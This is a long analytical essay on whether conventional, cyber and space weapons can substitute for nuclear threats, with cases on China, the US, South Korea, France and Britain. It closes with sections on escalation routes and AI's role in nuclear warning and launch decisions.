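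*CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* describes how President Jiang Zemin then told the armed forces to search urgently for more leverage, but had no strong views about which weapons would provide it. Small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and made recommendations. Zhu Guangya, a scientist who had overseen the design of China's warheads, doubted that threatening nuclear first use would work against a nuclear-armed opponent. Catching up with American conventional forces could have taken decades, while cyber, space and missile forces were faster to build. Threats to use them were also more credible than nuclear threats.

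China's choice also depended on what it could already make. Bombers could have delivered conventional weapons in much the same way as missiles, but in January 1996 a senior commander, Liu Huaqing, admitted that China's bombers were backward. Cunningham found that the Communist Party's ability to control a weapon mattered too, although officials seldom said so.

Cunningham uses three tests to decide whether a weapon can substitute for a nuclear threat. It must threaten large-scale damage that is hard to defend against, and its use must cross an important threshold in a limited war. It must also share technology with nuclear forces, so that using it carries some risk of accidental nuclear escalation, which is part of what makes the threat work. AI fails these tests because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though it could improve all of China's forces. Drones used to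 fail because their range was short and defenders could stop them, but she thinks Operation Spider's Web and better autonomous guidance have made them more plausible substitutes.

There is little evidence that strategic substitution deters the United States. Cunningham says no serious crisis has tested it, and that it would leave an enemy able to keep fighting or make its own nuclear threats. There has been no war over Taiwan, but that could have many causes.

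Some of the original attractions have also faded. Around 2010, China's leaders realised that their increasingly digital country was vulnerable to cyberattack, and they tightened control over offensive operations. Chinese analysts have since studied Russia's disappointing cyberattacks on Ukraine. The United States is moving towards large groups of small satellites, similar to the commercial Starlink network. Destroying ten satellites would remove half of a group of 20 large ones but only 2 per cent of a group of 500 small ones.

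In *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, Kania (2025) reviews the book favourably but thinks it needed more on how China would communicate its threats. Her main example is Volt Typhoon, in which Chinese hackers reportedly placed malware in American infrastructure. Chinese officials reportedly admitted this to surprised American counterparts and linked it to US support for Taiwan, but it is still unclear whether they meant to punish, coerce or deter. If the United States found such malware during a crisis, it could easily mistake a warning for the start of an attack.

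Kania also questions whether China could control escalation as carefully as its strategists expect. Cunningham found little evidence that any organisation coordinates the different kinds of deterrence. Party leaders prefer central control, but a fast-moving war might force them to delegate.

### What China's nuclear build-up implies

China's nuclear build-up is the most obvious challenge to Cunningham's theory. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States, and has about 620 today. Since 2020 it has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and says China has begun building a launch-on-warning capability.

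China also test-fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. They think it was an older type that cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes China's submarines now carry a longer-range replacement.

If other weapons can substitute for nuclear threats, it isn't obvious why China needs so many more warheads. Kania sees a mixture of insecurity and ambition, including a drive for "nuclear overmatch". Zhang, using Chinese sources, argues that China still sizes its force by the same standard, but against a different main adversary. China built its force in the 1980s to hit Soviet cities, and once it could do that, it stopped building weapons and producing fissile material. It had almost no ability to retaliate against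 the United States, which was then nearly an ally. After 2011, China came to see the United States as its main adversary and worried that its small force could not survive an American first strike and still get past missile defences.

A rough calculation shows how this worry could lead to a large build-up. Suppose 100 Chinese warheads can reach the United States and an American first strike destroys 90 per cent of them. On Pimpale's figures, the 44 American interceptors would have about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten survivors. If China had 400 such warheads, 40 would survive the same strike. The interceptors would stop about 24 of them on average, and about 16 would get through. China could therefore want several times as many warheads without seeking to match the American arsenal.

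Zhang's explanation fits the numbers better than overmatch does, since even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of what the United States has. But China might still find new uses for a larger force once it has one. Cunningham instead attributes the build-up to a change in who influences nuclear strategy inside China. She has found little evidence that Beijing now accepts nuclear first use or believes more strongly in nuclear threats. If Zhang is right, American restraint on missile defence should slow the build-up, but it may not help much if domestic politics is the cause.

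Both explanations are consistent with strategic substitution as an account of what China's conventional, cyber and space weapons are for. A state can build more warheads to make retaliation certain and still rely on other weapons to put pressure on an enemy. But the build-up shows that China's non-nuclear weapons were not enough to keep its nuclear force small, because they do not protect that force.

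Cunningham thinks China could keep this approach, turn to threats of nuclear first use, or build conventional forces strong enough to win decisively. AI might make the last option more attractive if it gave China a large battlefield advantage. Kania replies that these options are compatible and that China seems to be investing in all of them, although it hasn't clearly changed its position on first use. If China's economy weakens, its spending choices should show which option matters most to it.

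### The United States reduces nuclear roles, then restores some

American plans for a long-range conventional missile grew partly out of a debate about small nuclear warheads. After the Cold War, some officials wanted very low-yield nuclear weapons to destroy new weapons programmes in hostile states. Sauer recounts that sceptics preferred accurate conventional missiles with ground-penetrating warheads, because these would not make nuclear war easier to start. In 2003, the George W. Bush administration began funding research on prompt global strike, which aimed to produce a conventional missile that could hit a target anywhere in the world within an hour.

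When Congress objected to putting conventional warheads on nuclear missiles, the Obama administration proposed separate missiles for them. This work eventually led to hypersonic missiles that the Army launches from trucks and the Navy plans to launch from ships. These fly a few thousand kilometres, so they have to be launched from much closer to their targets than the missiles in the original plan.

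In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration called American conventional forces "an effective deterrent in all but the most extreme circumstances". In 2013 it told the Pentagon to strengthen non-nuclear forces, work out what they could achieve, and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in deterring non-nuclear attacks. This is probably the closest an American government has come to adopting a mixed posture.

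The American stockpile shrank from 5,113 warheads in 2009 to 3,748 in 2023, by the government's count, mostly because the United States retired surplus warheads. Prompt global strike cannot explain the reduction, because the United States had not deployed any of the missiles.

The idea had a stronger effect on rivals. Sauer writes that Russia feared the combination of American missile defences and precise conventional missiles, especially in the 1990s, when its own nuclear forces were in poor condition. After the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia spent much more on hypersonic weapons, including the nuclear-capable Avangard.

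American policy has since moved back towards conventional-nuclear integration, which means planning and operating both kinds of force as parts of one strategy. *Back to the Future* (Wirtz and Larsen, 2026) traces the change from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush withdrew all ground-based tactical nuclear weapons and those on surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft. The United States kept nuclear warheads for its Tomahawk cruise missiles in storage until it retired them under the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review. The Navy now plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines by the mid-2030s.

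Supporters of integration start from the danger Ford described, that a rival losing a conventional war might use a small nuclear weapon. Most warheads on America's long-range missiles are too powerful for a limited reply, and the missiles might have to fly over another nuclear-armed country, so a president might do nothing. Supporters want a low-yield weapon in the region so that neither rivals nor allies expect the president to do nothing. They don't think the United States has to match every Russian or Chinese weapon.

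Critics worry about entanglement, the overlap between conventional and nuclear systems that can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. Spreading nuclear weapons among units that now have only conventional ones would create many more overlaps. Wirtz and Larsen accept this and note that it was one reason for the withdrawals of 1991. But they argue that the risk also deters, as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. In their view, integration means deliberately raising the risk of nuclear war to strengthen a mostly conventional defence, and it is "unfortunately, once again necessary".

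Whether it is worth doing depends on two probabilities. Let w be the yearly chance of a major regional war and e the chance that such a war becomes nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear war by this route is

w × e

If w is 1 per cent and e is 10 per cent, the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent. If integration raised e to 15 per cent, it would have to cut w by a third to keep that risk the same. Supporters hope that integration would reduce e as well, because a rival would expect a nuclear reply to its first use of a nuclear weapon. Critics expect accidents and confusion to increase e. Wirtz and Larsen cite studies in which most plausible nuclear wars in Asia begin with conventional fighting. That is a good reason to plan for such wars, but it doesn't show whether integration would raise or lower e.

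By late 2026 the American government had chosen to expand the role of nuclear weapons. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. In August, Elbridge Colby said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" to deal with nuclear escalation in a conventional war.

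The conventional side of the US posture is growing too. In 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission asked for long-range conventional missiles "in greater quantities than currently planned", according to Sauer, but didn't recommend a smaller role for nuclear weapons. Some of the new missiles might become nuclear. Peters and Glickman propose putting a nuclear warhead on a ground-launched hypersonic missile, which would reverse the purpose of the programme that began in 2003.

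The deterrent effects of American nuclear and conventional forces are hard to separate. Neither Russia nor China has attacked the United States or a treaty ally, but both would have had to consider conventional defeat as well as nuclear war.

### South Korea's conventional deterrent

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on the United States' promise of nuclear protection. It has also built a large force of conventional missiles, which Sauer describes as its main deterrent against North Korea apart from that promise.

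South Korea has three plans for a war with North Korea. Under the first, called Kill Chain, it would find North Korean missiles and destroy them when they seemed about to launch. Under the second, missile defences would try to stop any that were launched. Under the third, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would attack North Korea's leaders and their command posts. South Korea has built the Hyunmoo-5 ballistic missile for such attacks, with a very heavy warhead that can reach deep bunkers.

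The main weakness of conventional punishment is that it may do too little damage, and threatening the leaders is a way around this. A government may be willing to lose bridges and power stations, but its leader probably values his own life highly. The threat is also fairly credible, because South Korea would already be under attack and would not have to use nuclear weapons. South Korea would still have to find the leader, who would be hiding.

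In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), the best-known study of this strategy, Ian Bowers and Henrik Stålhane Hiim argued that it was a rational way for South Korea to deter the North and insure itself against abandonment by the United States. But it could also make the peninsula less stable, because if North Korea fears for its missiles and leaders, it has a reason to build more weapons and use them early. The strategy would also complicate arms control, since North Korea would have to worry about South Korea's conventional missiles as well as American nuclear ones.

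Their argument is convincing, and the threshold for striking first helps to show why American protection matters to it. Suppose North Korea's leader would lose 95 by using nuclear weapons first, because of American retaliation, and 100 if his enemies struck first and disarmed him. At the start of a crisis he would have to be 95 per cent sure of an attack before striking made sense. If he was already losing a conventional war and expected to lose 90 even without a disarming attack, the threshold would fall to

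(95 − 90) / (100 − 90)

or 50 per cent. South Korean missiles that destroyed his command posts could push him towards that point. If he also doubted that the United States would retaliate, his expected loss from striking first would fall below 90, and he would have a reason to strike whatever he thought his enemies were about to do.

North Korea responded to the threat against its leaders with a law, passed in September 2022, that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law may discourage an attack on the leaders, but it also makes a false alarm about one more dangerous. Better AI for finding mobile launchers would add to North Korea's fears.

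It is unclear whether South Korea's missiles deter North Korea. In 2010, an international investigation blamed the North for sinking a South Korean warship and killing 46 sailors, and later that year the North shelled a South Korean island, killing four people. It has not carried out as deadly an attack on South Korean forces or territory since. But American troops and nuclear weapons have protected South Korea throughout, and the missiles have not stopped the North from enlarging its nuclear arsenal.

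Wirtz and Larsen cite the Washington Declaration of 2023, in which the United States and South Korea agreed to plan for South Korean conventional support of American nuclear operations. They also quote an analysis from April 2025 that lists South Korea and Poland as publicly calling for American nuclear weapons on their soil. If that accurately describes opinion in Seoul, South Korea's strong conventional force has not removed the desire for nuclear protection.

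Other American allies may copy parts of South Korea's approach. Kania suggests that strategic substitution could appeal to non-nuclear states that doubt American promises, and gives Taiwan as an example. Taiwan is acquiring precision missiles and more drones so that China would suffer greater losses if it attacked.

### France, Britain and "forward deterrence"

France has long limited its nuclear weapons to deterring attacks on its vital interests. It has no tactical nuclear weapons and rejects the idea of a gradually escalating nuclear war, though it reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot. Its conventional forces therefore have to deal with all lesser threats.

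President Emmanuel Macron kept these principles in his speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*. He also ordered an increase in the number of warheads, which CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls the first since 1992. France now has about 290 warheads, but Macron said it would no longer publish figures.

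Macron said that one French submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War. He wanted more warheads because rivals' defences are improving, regional powers are emerging, and adversaries might coordinate with one another. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, says that France does not base the size of its arsenal on other countries' nuclear or conventional forces. This is hard to reconcile with Macron's first reason. France can ignore the number of Russian warheads, but it has to consider how many French warheads would get past Russian missile defences.

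Macron also argued that a major war could break out in Europe without becoming nuclear. He pointed out that missiles had recently fallen on nuclear-armed countries and said that something similar could one day happen in Europe. To manage such a war, he wanted better early warning, stronger air defences and conventional missiles that could strike deep inside enemy territory.

This conventional half is much less advanced than the nuclear one. France already has cruise missiles for its aircraft, ships and submarines. But Fayet (2026) found in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* that no French long-range, ground-launched conventional missile was in development in April, because the state had yet to choose between competing designs. A joint European project for long-range missiles, begun in 2024, had produced letters of intent but no agreement on how to use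 the weapons.

Vautrin has since said that France will spend an additional €1.2 billion on deep-strike weapons, including conventional ballistic missiles and long-range drones that can be mass-produced. Fayet puts annual spending on nuclear deterrence at between €6 billion and €7 billion. Even if France spent the whole increase in a single year, it would equal at most a fifth of the nuclear budget.

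The most novel part of Macron's plan is "forward deterrence". Allies can take part in French nuclear exercises, support nuclear operations with their own conventional forces, and temporarily host French aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. He compared spreading the aircraft across Europe to submarines disappearing into the ocean. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of disabling any one air base, it would have a 73 per cent chance of disabling all the bases if there were three, but only a 43 per cent chance if there were eight.

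Macron named eight partners in the plan in March, including Britain, Germany and Poland. Finland and Norway had joined by October, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Italy declined to join, and the three Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, are not members. A German air base temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable French jet in July, as Höller (2026) reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*.

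French and British aircraft then practised a nuclear strike together for the first time (Ruitenberg, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, October 2026). In November, France held its first nuclear-deterrence exercise with Sweden, without nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

French officials think their protection might be more believable than America's because the fate of France's neighbours matters more to France than to the United States. This is a reasonable answer to the main doubt about American protection. But Macron refused to give a firm guarantee because he thought it would lower the nuclear threshold and make France more predictable. He also kept the definition of vital interests and the decision to launch entirely under French control. Fayet stresses that France is not offering an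 American-style umbrella, because it would be defending its own interests abroad rather than its allies' interests as such.

Without a guarantee, allies need conventional forces even more for attacks that France might not treat as a threat to itself. If Russia hit power stations in Poland, for instance, the French president would have no limited nuclear options short of the single nuclear warning.

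Britain is also adding long-range conventional weapons while enlarging its nuclear force. Its nuclear missiles are launched from submarines, and in 2021 it raised the planned ceiling on its warheads from 180 to 260. In its 2025 defence review, the government promised up to 7,000 British-made long-range conventional weapons. It is also developing a conventional missile with Germany that should fly more than 2,000 kilometres.

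There is little direct evidence that French or British weapons deter Russia, because American forces protect most of the same countries. The deterrent effect of French and British weapons would be easier to test if the United States had withdrawn from Europe.

### Has conventional strength kept nuclear forces small?

Many states have had strong conventional forces while their nuclear forces shrank. To show that conventional strength allowed the nuclear reductions, one would need evidence that conventional weapons took over a task that nuclear weapons had performed or would otherwise have been given.

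| Case | Task for conventional weapons | What happened to the nuclear force | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States before 1988 | Destroying aircraft and submarines | Retired most nuclear weapons for these tasks | Better guidance made large explosions less necessary |
| United States in 1991 | Fighting regional wars | Withdrew most tactical nuclear weapons | The Soviet threat was collapsing |
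| China, 1999 to 2019 | Threatening to escalate a war over Taiwan | Stayed small | Leaders already believed that a small force was enough |
| China since 2019 | The same | More than doubled | Fear of American counterforce and missile defences, domestic changes |
| South Korea | Pre-emptive strikes and retaliation | Remained non-nuclear | American nuclear protection |
| France and Britain since 2021 | Fighting below the nuclear threshold | Planned larger arsenals | Stronger rivals and missile defences |

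The American nuclear air-defence and anti-submarine weapons are the clearest example of replacement, because the Soviet threat was still serious and better conventional weapons could do the same jobs. But the United States still had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads in the late 1980s, so this changed only one part of a huge arsenal. The withdrawals of 1991 were larger, although Wirtz and Larsen attribute them mainly to the declining Soviet threat. Washington has started to reverse those withdrawals as Russia and China have come to seem more dangerous.

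China's case is harder to judge. Its nuclear force was small long before it had advanced conventional missiles, so conventional strength can't be the original reason for the force's size. Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao Zedong thought four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country such as West Germany.

China's investment in non-nuclear weapons may still have helped to keep its nuclear force small. Zhang writes that after the border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. Thirty years later, when the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade again made China feel weak, its officers recommended cyber, space and missile forces instead. The comparison is only suggestive, because a Soviet army on the border was a different danger from American intervention over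 Taiwan. But it is the best evidence that non-nuclear weapons can serve a frightened government as an alternative to nuclear ones.

South Korea's conventional missiles may make a nuclear programme seem less urgent. American protection and the likely penalties for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are at least as good an explanation for why the country has not built nuclear weapons, and opinion polls there have repeatedly found majorities in favour of a national nuclear arsenal.

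Conventional weapons did not replace nuclear retaliation in any of these cases. That task mostly determines how small a nuclear force can safely be, and the safe minimum depends largely on what rivals build. Conventional strength can therefore help one state rely less on nuclear weapons while leading another to build more. Zhang thinks American counterforce and missile defences are driving China's build-up, and supporters of new American theatre nuclear weapons now cite that build-up as a reason to deploy them.

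## How conventional attacks could lead to nuclear use

A conventional war between nuclear-armed states could become nuclear in several ways. Conventional strikes could destroy some of a state's nuclear weapons. They could hit a radar, satellite or communications link that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, which could look like the start of a nuclear attack. One side could fire a missile whose warhead the other cannot identify. Or a state could be losing so fast that its leaders fear they will soon be unable to use their nuclear weapons.

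Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in a SIPRI paper on military AI, distinguish deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act. In most of the cases below, a state would deliberately use nuclear weapons first, in response to an attack that was not meant to provoke nuclear use.

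### Attacks that really weaken nuclear forces

A conventional bombing campaign can lead to nuclear use if some of the airfields, missile units and submarines it hits turn out to have a nuclear role. If a country had 40 launchers and was losing two a night, half would be gone in ten days, and its leaders could estimate when too few would remain to retaliate. They would then have a reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons before that point. Russia showed restraint after Operation Spider's Web, but it had lost only a small part of a large force.

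The attacker might hit nuclear-related targets without knowing it. If it struck 300 to 500 targets a day, as American forces did in Iran, and one in 100 had a nuclear role missing from its database, it would hit three to five such targets a day. Faster targeting gives the victim less time to decide how to respond and the attacker less time to check each site.

Software could also help commanders avoid nuclear sites by comparing every proposed target with a list of sites to spare. But it can protect only the sites on the list, and a state that hides its nuclear launchers among conventional ones makes them harder to find and to spare.

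### Shared radars, satellites and communications

Entanglement can make an attack look like a threat to nuclear forces even if it destroys no nuclear weapons. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles and can trigger missile defences. An enemy in a regional war might blind the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences. The United States would also lose some of its warning of a nuclear attack, and could not be sure whether the enemy had intended that.

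Cyberattacks are even harder to interpret, because the victim may find an intruder in a network shared by conventional and nuclear forces before it knows the intruder's purpose. In an example from SIPRI, one state uses AI for a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of force, and the target responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people would take this risk. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with military officers, officials and academics. Many players who had a tool for hacking their opponent's nuclear command system used it. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with such a tool also launched a nuclear attack.

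### A worked case: the loss of an early-warning radar

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, are fighting a regional war. Red has a large radar that detects ballistic missiles and also helps direct its air defences. Blue destroys the radar with cruise missiles to open a path for its aircraft, and has no plan to attack Red's nuclear forces.

Red doesn't know this. Before the strike, its leaders thought there was a 2 per cent chance that Blue was about to attack their nuclear forces. They believe Blue would be 90 per cent likely to hit the radar first if it were planning such an attack, and 10 per cent likely to hit it in an ordinary air campaign. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability after a piece of evidence, their estimate becomes

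(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1)

or about 16 per cent. The attack is still probably conventional, but the danger looks eight times as great as it did the day before.

The strike also increases what Red would lose by waiting. With the radar, Red could have launched its silo missiles before Blue's warheads landed and destroyed some of the weapons Blue was holding back. Suppose Red would lose 80 by striking first, and its loss from being struck first rises from 90 to 100 without the radar. If Red is also losing the regional war, suppose it would lose 75 from that defeat even without a nuclear attack. The threshold for striking first, C_f / C_w with the adjustment for a losing state, then changes as follows.

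| | Radar working | Radar destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Red's estimate that a nuclear-disarming attack is coming | 2% | 16% |
| Threshold if Red is not losing the war | 89% | 80% |
| Threshold if Red is losing the war | 33% | 20% |

If the regional war is going tolerably, Red's estimate of the chance that it faces a disarming plan is 31 percentage points below the level at which striking first makes sense. If Red is losing, the gap is only four points, and destroying a second radar could close it. Even if Red treated that second strike as weak evidence, only twice as likely under a disarming plan as under an ordinary campaign, its estimate would rise to about 27 per cent.

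Red might also consider a limited strike, such as one nuclear explosion meant to frighten Blue into stopping. If Red expected to lose 77 that way, the threshold would be (77 − 75) / (100 − 75), or 8 per cent, and Red would already have passed it after the first radar strike.

Blue, meanwhile, sees Red move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. Blue thinks Red would do this 95 per cent of the time if it were preparing to use nuclear weapons. If Blue understands how alarming its own strike looked, it will expect Red to disperse the launchers half the time even if Red is only frightened, and its estimate that Red is about to use nuclear weapons rises only from 1 to 2 per cent. If Blue assumes that Red knows the strike was limited, it might expect Red to disperse them only 5 per cent of the time when Red is not preparing to use nuclear weapons. Its estimate then rises from 1 to 16 per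 cent, mostly because it has misjudged what Red knows.

The lost radar would also have been a check on other sensors. In the false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because it showed so few missiles and partly because ground radars had not detected them, according to War on the Rocks. If Red's satellites gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of days and the radar wrongly confirmed one in 100 of those alarms, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm in a 30-day war would be 0.3 per cent. Without the radar, the chance of at least one false alarm with no radar check would be 26 per cent.

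AI could make Red's position worse by counting the same evidence twice. A program that collected signs of an impending attack might receive reports of the radar's silence from both the air-defence network and the missile-warning command, and treat them as two separate events. With the original figures, it would report a 62 per cent chance of attack. If the program gave only its conclusion, a leader with only minutes to decide would have little chance of finding the error, and automation bias would make the leader less likely to check.

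The Soviet Union had a cruder version of this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz recount how it built a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, then fed it selective data that confirmed Soviet fears. The biased results contributed to the 1983 scare, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. An enemy could deliberately produce the same effect by feeding false data to a modern system.

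A better program would help, for instance by identifying the strike as part of a pattern of attacks on air defences, or by combining data from the remaining sensors to partly replace the radar. Blue's software could flag the target's nuclear role and suggest jamming it for an hour instead of striking it.

SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic early-warning radar. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Russia had little reason to think the attacks were preparation for a nuclear first strike. It would have had much more reason to think so if American missiles had done the same damage.

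### Missiles that could carry either warhead

Russia's Iskander launchers fire short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States uses nuclear-capable bombers for conventional attacks on ships. The country under attack can see the missile or bomber coming but has to guess whether it is carrying nuclear weapons.

Counting an opponent's warheads gives the target state only a rough estimate of whether an incoming salvo is nuclear. If 5 per cent of a missile type carried nuclear warheads and the attacker chose missiles at random, a salvo of 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. Attackers don't choose at random, so the target state has to judge their intentions, and it has little time to do so if the two states are neighbours like India and Pakistan.

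Uncertainty about whether an incoming missile is nuclear or conventional matters most when its target is important to nuclear forces. A state whose nuclear forces could survive the strike can wait to find out. If the missile is heading for the state's only command bunker, waiting could leave it unable to retaliate, so it has a reason to assume the worst and fire. Russia has fired conventionally armed Iskander missiles, which can also carry nuclear warheads, throughout the war in Ukraine. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so its response is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react.

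AI can help less with telling nuclear missiles from conventional ones than with most warning problems. It can quickly predict where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile's path follows physical laws. But it can't observe the warhead, and there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks from which it could learn the difference. It would probably help most before launch, by detecting whether crews had moved nuclear warheads out of storage. False alarms about that would make every later launch look more threatening.

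### Losing too fast to respond

In the last route, the attacker might avoid striking any nuclear weapons or radars. Conventional strikes cut the defender's communications and kill its commanders, and its army starts to collapse. Its leaders expect to lose control of the country, and with it their nuclear forces, within days or hours. They could accept defeat, use nuclear weapons while they still can, or change their launch procedures so that they don't have to decide yet.

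*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that fear of AI-driven speed could push states towards launch on warning, or towards giving commanders advance authority to launch so that killing the leader does not prevent retaliation. Advance authority can relieve the pressure to fire early, but it allows more people to decide to launch. If 20 commanders each had a 0.1 per cent chance of misusing their authority during a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 per cent.

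American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet Perimeter system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act on it.

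AI might relieve the time pressure on leaders by recognising an attack sooner. If a leader has 15 minutes and analysts need six to assess the data, cutting their work to one minute gives the leader 14 minutes instead of nine. Horowitz thinks the extra time could let leaders think more slowly and deliberately. The benefit disappears if the armed forces respond by removing the analysts, or if the leader spends the saved minutes waiting for someone to explain the AI's assessment.

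A leader facing collapse also needs to know whether the enemy intends to stop, which no sensor can record. SIPRI points out that AI is much worse at inferring intentions than at tracking objects. A system that confidently projected the last three days' advance into the next three could convince a government that it was about to fall, even if the attacker had a limited aim. Conventional missiles held in reserve would at least give that government an alternative to nuclear use.

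Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt this route. Nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat and for nuclear use under stress and with little time, so a faster war need not overturn those plans. He makes an exception for states whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, since the strikes that win the conventional war would also damage the nuclear chain of command.

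### Confidence in the second strike

Horowitz mainly argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces when they are more confident that they can retaliate. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can leave an unreliable program out of its warning system, but a state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first hour may accept the program's errors.

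The reasoning can be put as a comparison. Let s be the chance that a state could retaliate with its present system and s′ the chance with automated launch. Let V be what its leaders would give to be certain of retaliating, e the chance that automation causes a mistaken launch, and A the loss from such a launch. Automation looks worthwhile to them if

(s′ − s) × V > e × A

Suppose being certain to retaliate is worth 50 (V), an accident does 1,000 units of harm (A), and the software has a 1 per cent chance of causing one (e), so the expected harm is 10. A state with secure submarines might raise its chance of retaliating from 97 to 99 per cent, a gain worth 1. A state with a few exposed launchers might raise its chance from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 15. Only the second state gains more than the expected harm, so only it has a reason to switch the software on, even though both states have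 the same software and dislike accidents equally.

On this account, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, both of which Horowitz names, would be the most tempted to automate. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes is consistent with his view, though it doesn't show that the country has built an automated launch system. A strong state that uses AI to hunt a weak rival's launchers may therefore push the rival into automating, and would then face a smaller but more accident-prone force. Small states could choose safer options, such as more launchers or buried communications, but these cost more than software.

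It is plausible that states with secure second-strike forces are less likely to adopt risky nuclear procedures, but Horowitz accepts that there is little evidence yet. Existing launch postures don't fit the claim well. Russia and the United States have the largest and most varied forces, yet both can launch on warning. France has no such policy, and India usually stores its warheads separately from its launchers. One explanation is that launch on warning requires expensive sensors and is most useful for protecting silos, and the two largest powers have many of them. Even so, a secure second strike has not been enough to make either country give up this risky procedure.

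Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo would reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz reasonably attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its weaker conventional forces, which make it rely more on nuclear weapons. Confidence in its second strike is therefore only part of the explanation.

### Would leaders delegate the decision?

Sceptics think automated launch is unlikely because leaders prefer to control escalation themselves. Armed forces want reliable weapons, test them strictly, and are increasingly aware that algorithms can fail on unfamiliar data. Most nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will remain in control of nuclear use.

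American practice supports the sceptics so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence and office work. Some AI work for nuclear operations continues, for example on the cybersecurity of command systems.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin disagree, arguing that the United States may need an AI-based automated response system because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time for a human decision. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their officers might prefer to have fewer people involved in a launch. But they might also distrust a machine that could start a war without their order.

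The sceptics are probably right about the final decision to launch, at least for states that are not desperate, but human control of that decision removes less of the danger than it seems to. In the radar case, Red's leader has full control and can still start a nuclear war because a program counted one event twice. France, Russia and the United States each let a single leader order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. If several people had to approve the order, one of them might question the program's figure, provided they didn't all rely on the same screen.

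### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten others, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel to make swerving impossible. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain to test whether this would work.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Either Putin would decide whether to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when it detected the attack. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether they would support crossing Putin's red line.

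The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Automating the threat raised their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, compared with an explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself. The share strongly opposed to crossing the red line was 20 per cent with automation and 11 per cent without it. Automation also made people think an accidental launch was more likely, by about 13 points.

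The second, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The third sample was 117 members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order. They rated the chance of nuclear use about the same under Putin's control (38.5 per cent) as under automation (39.1 per cent), but were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have seen automation as an easier excuse for backing down.

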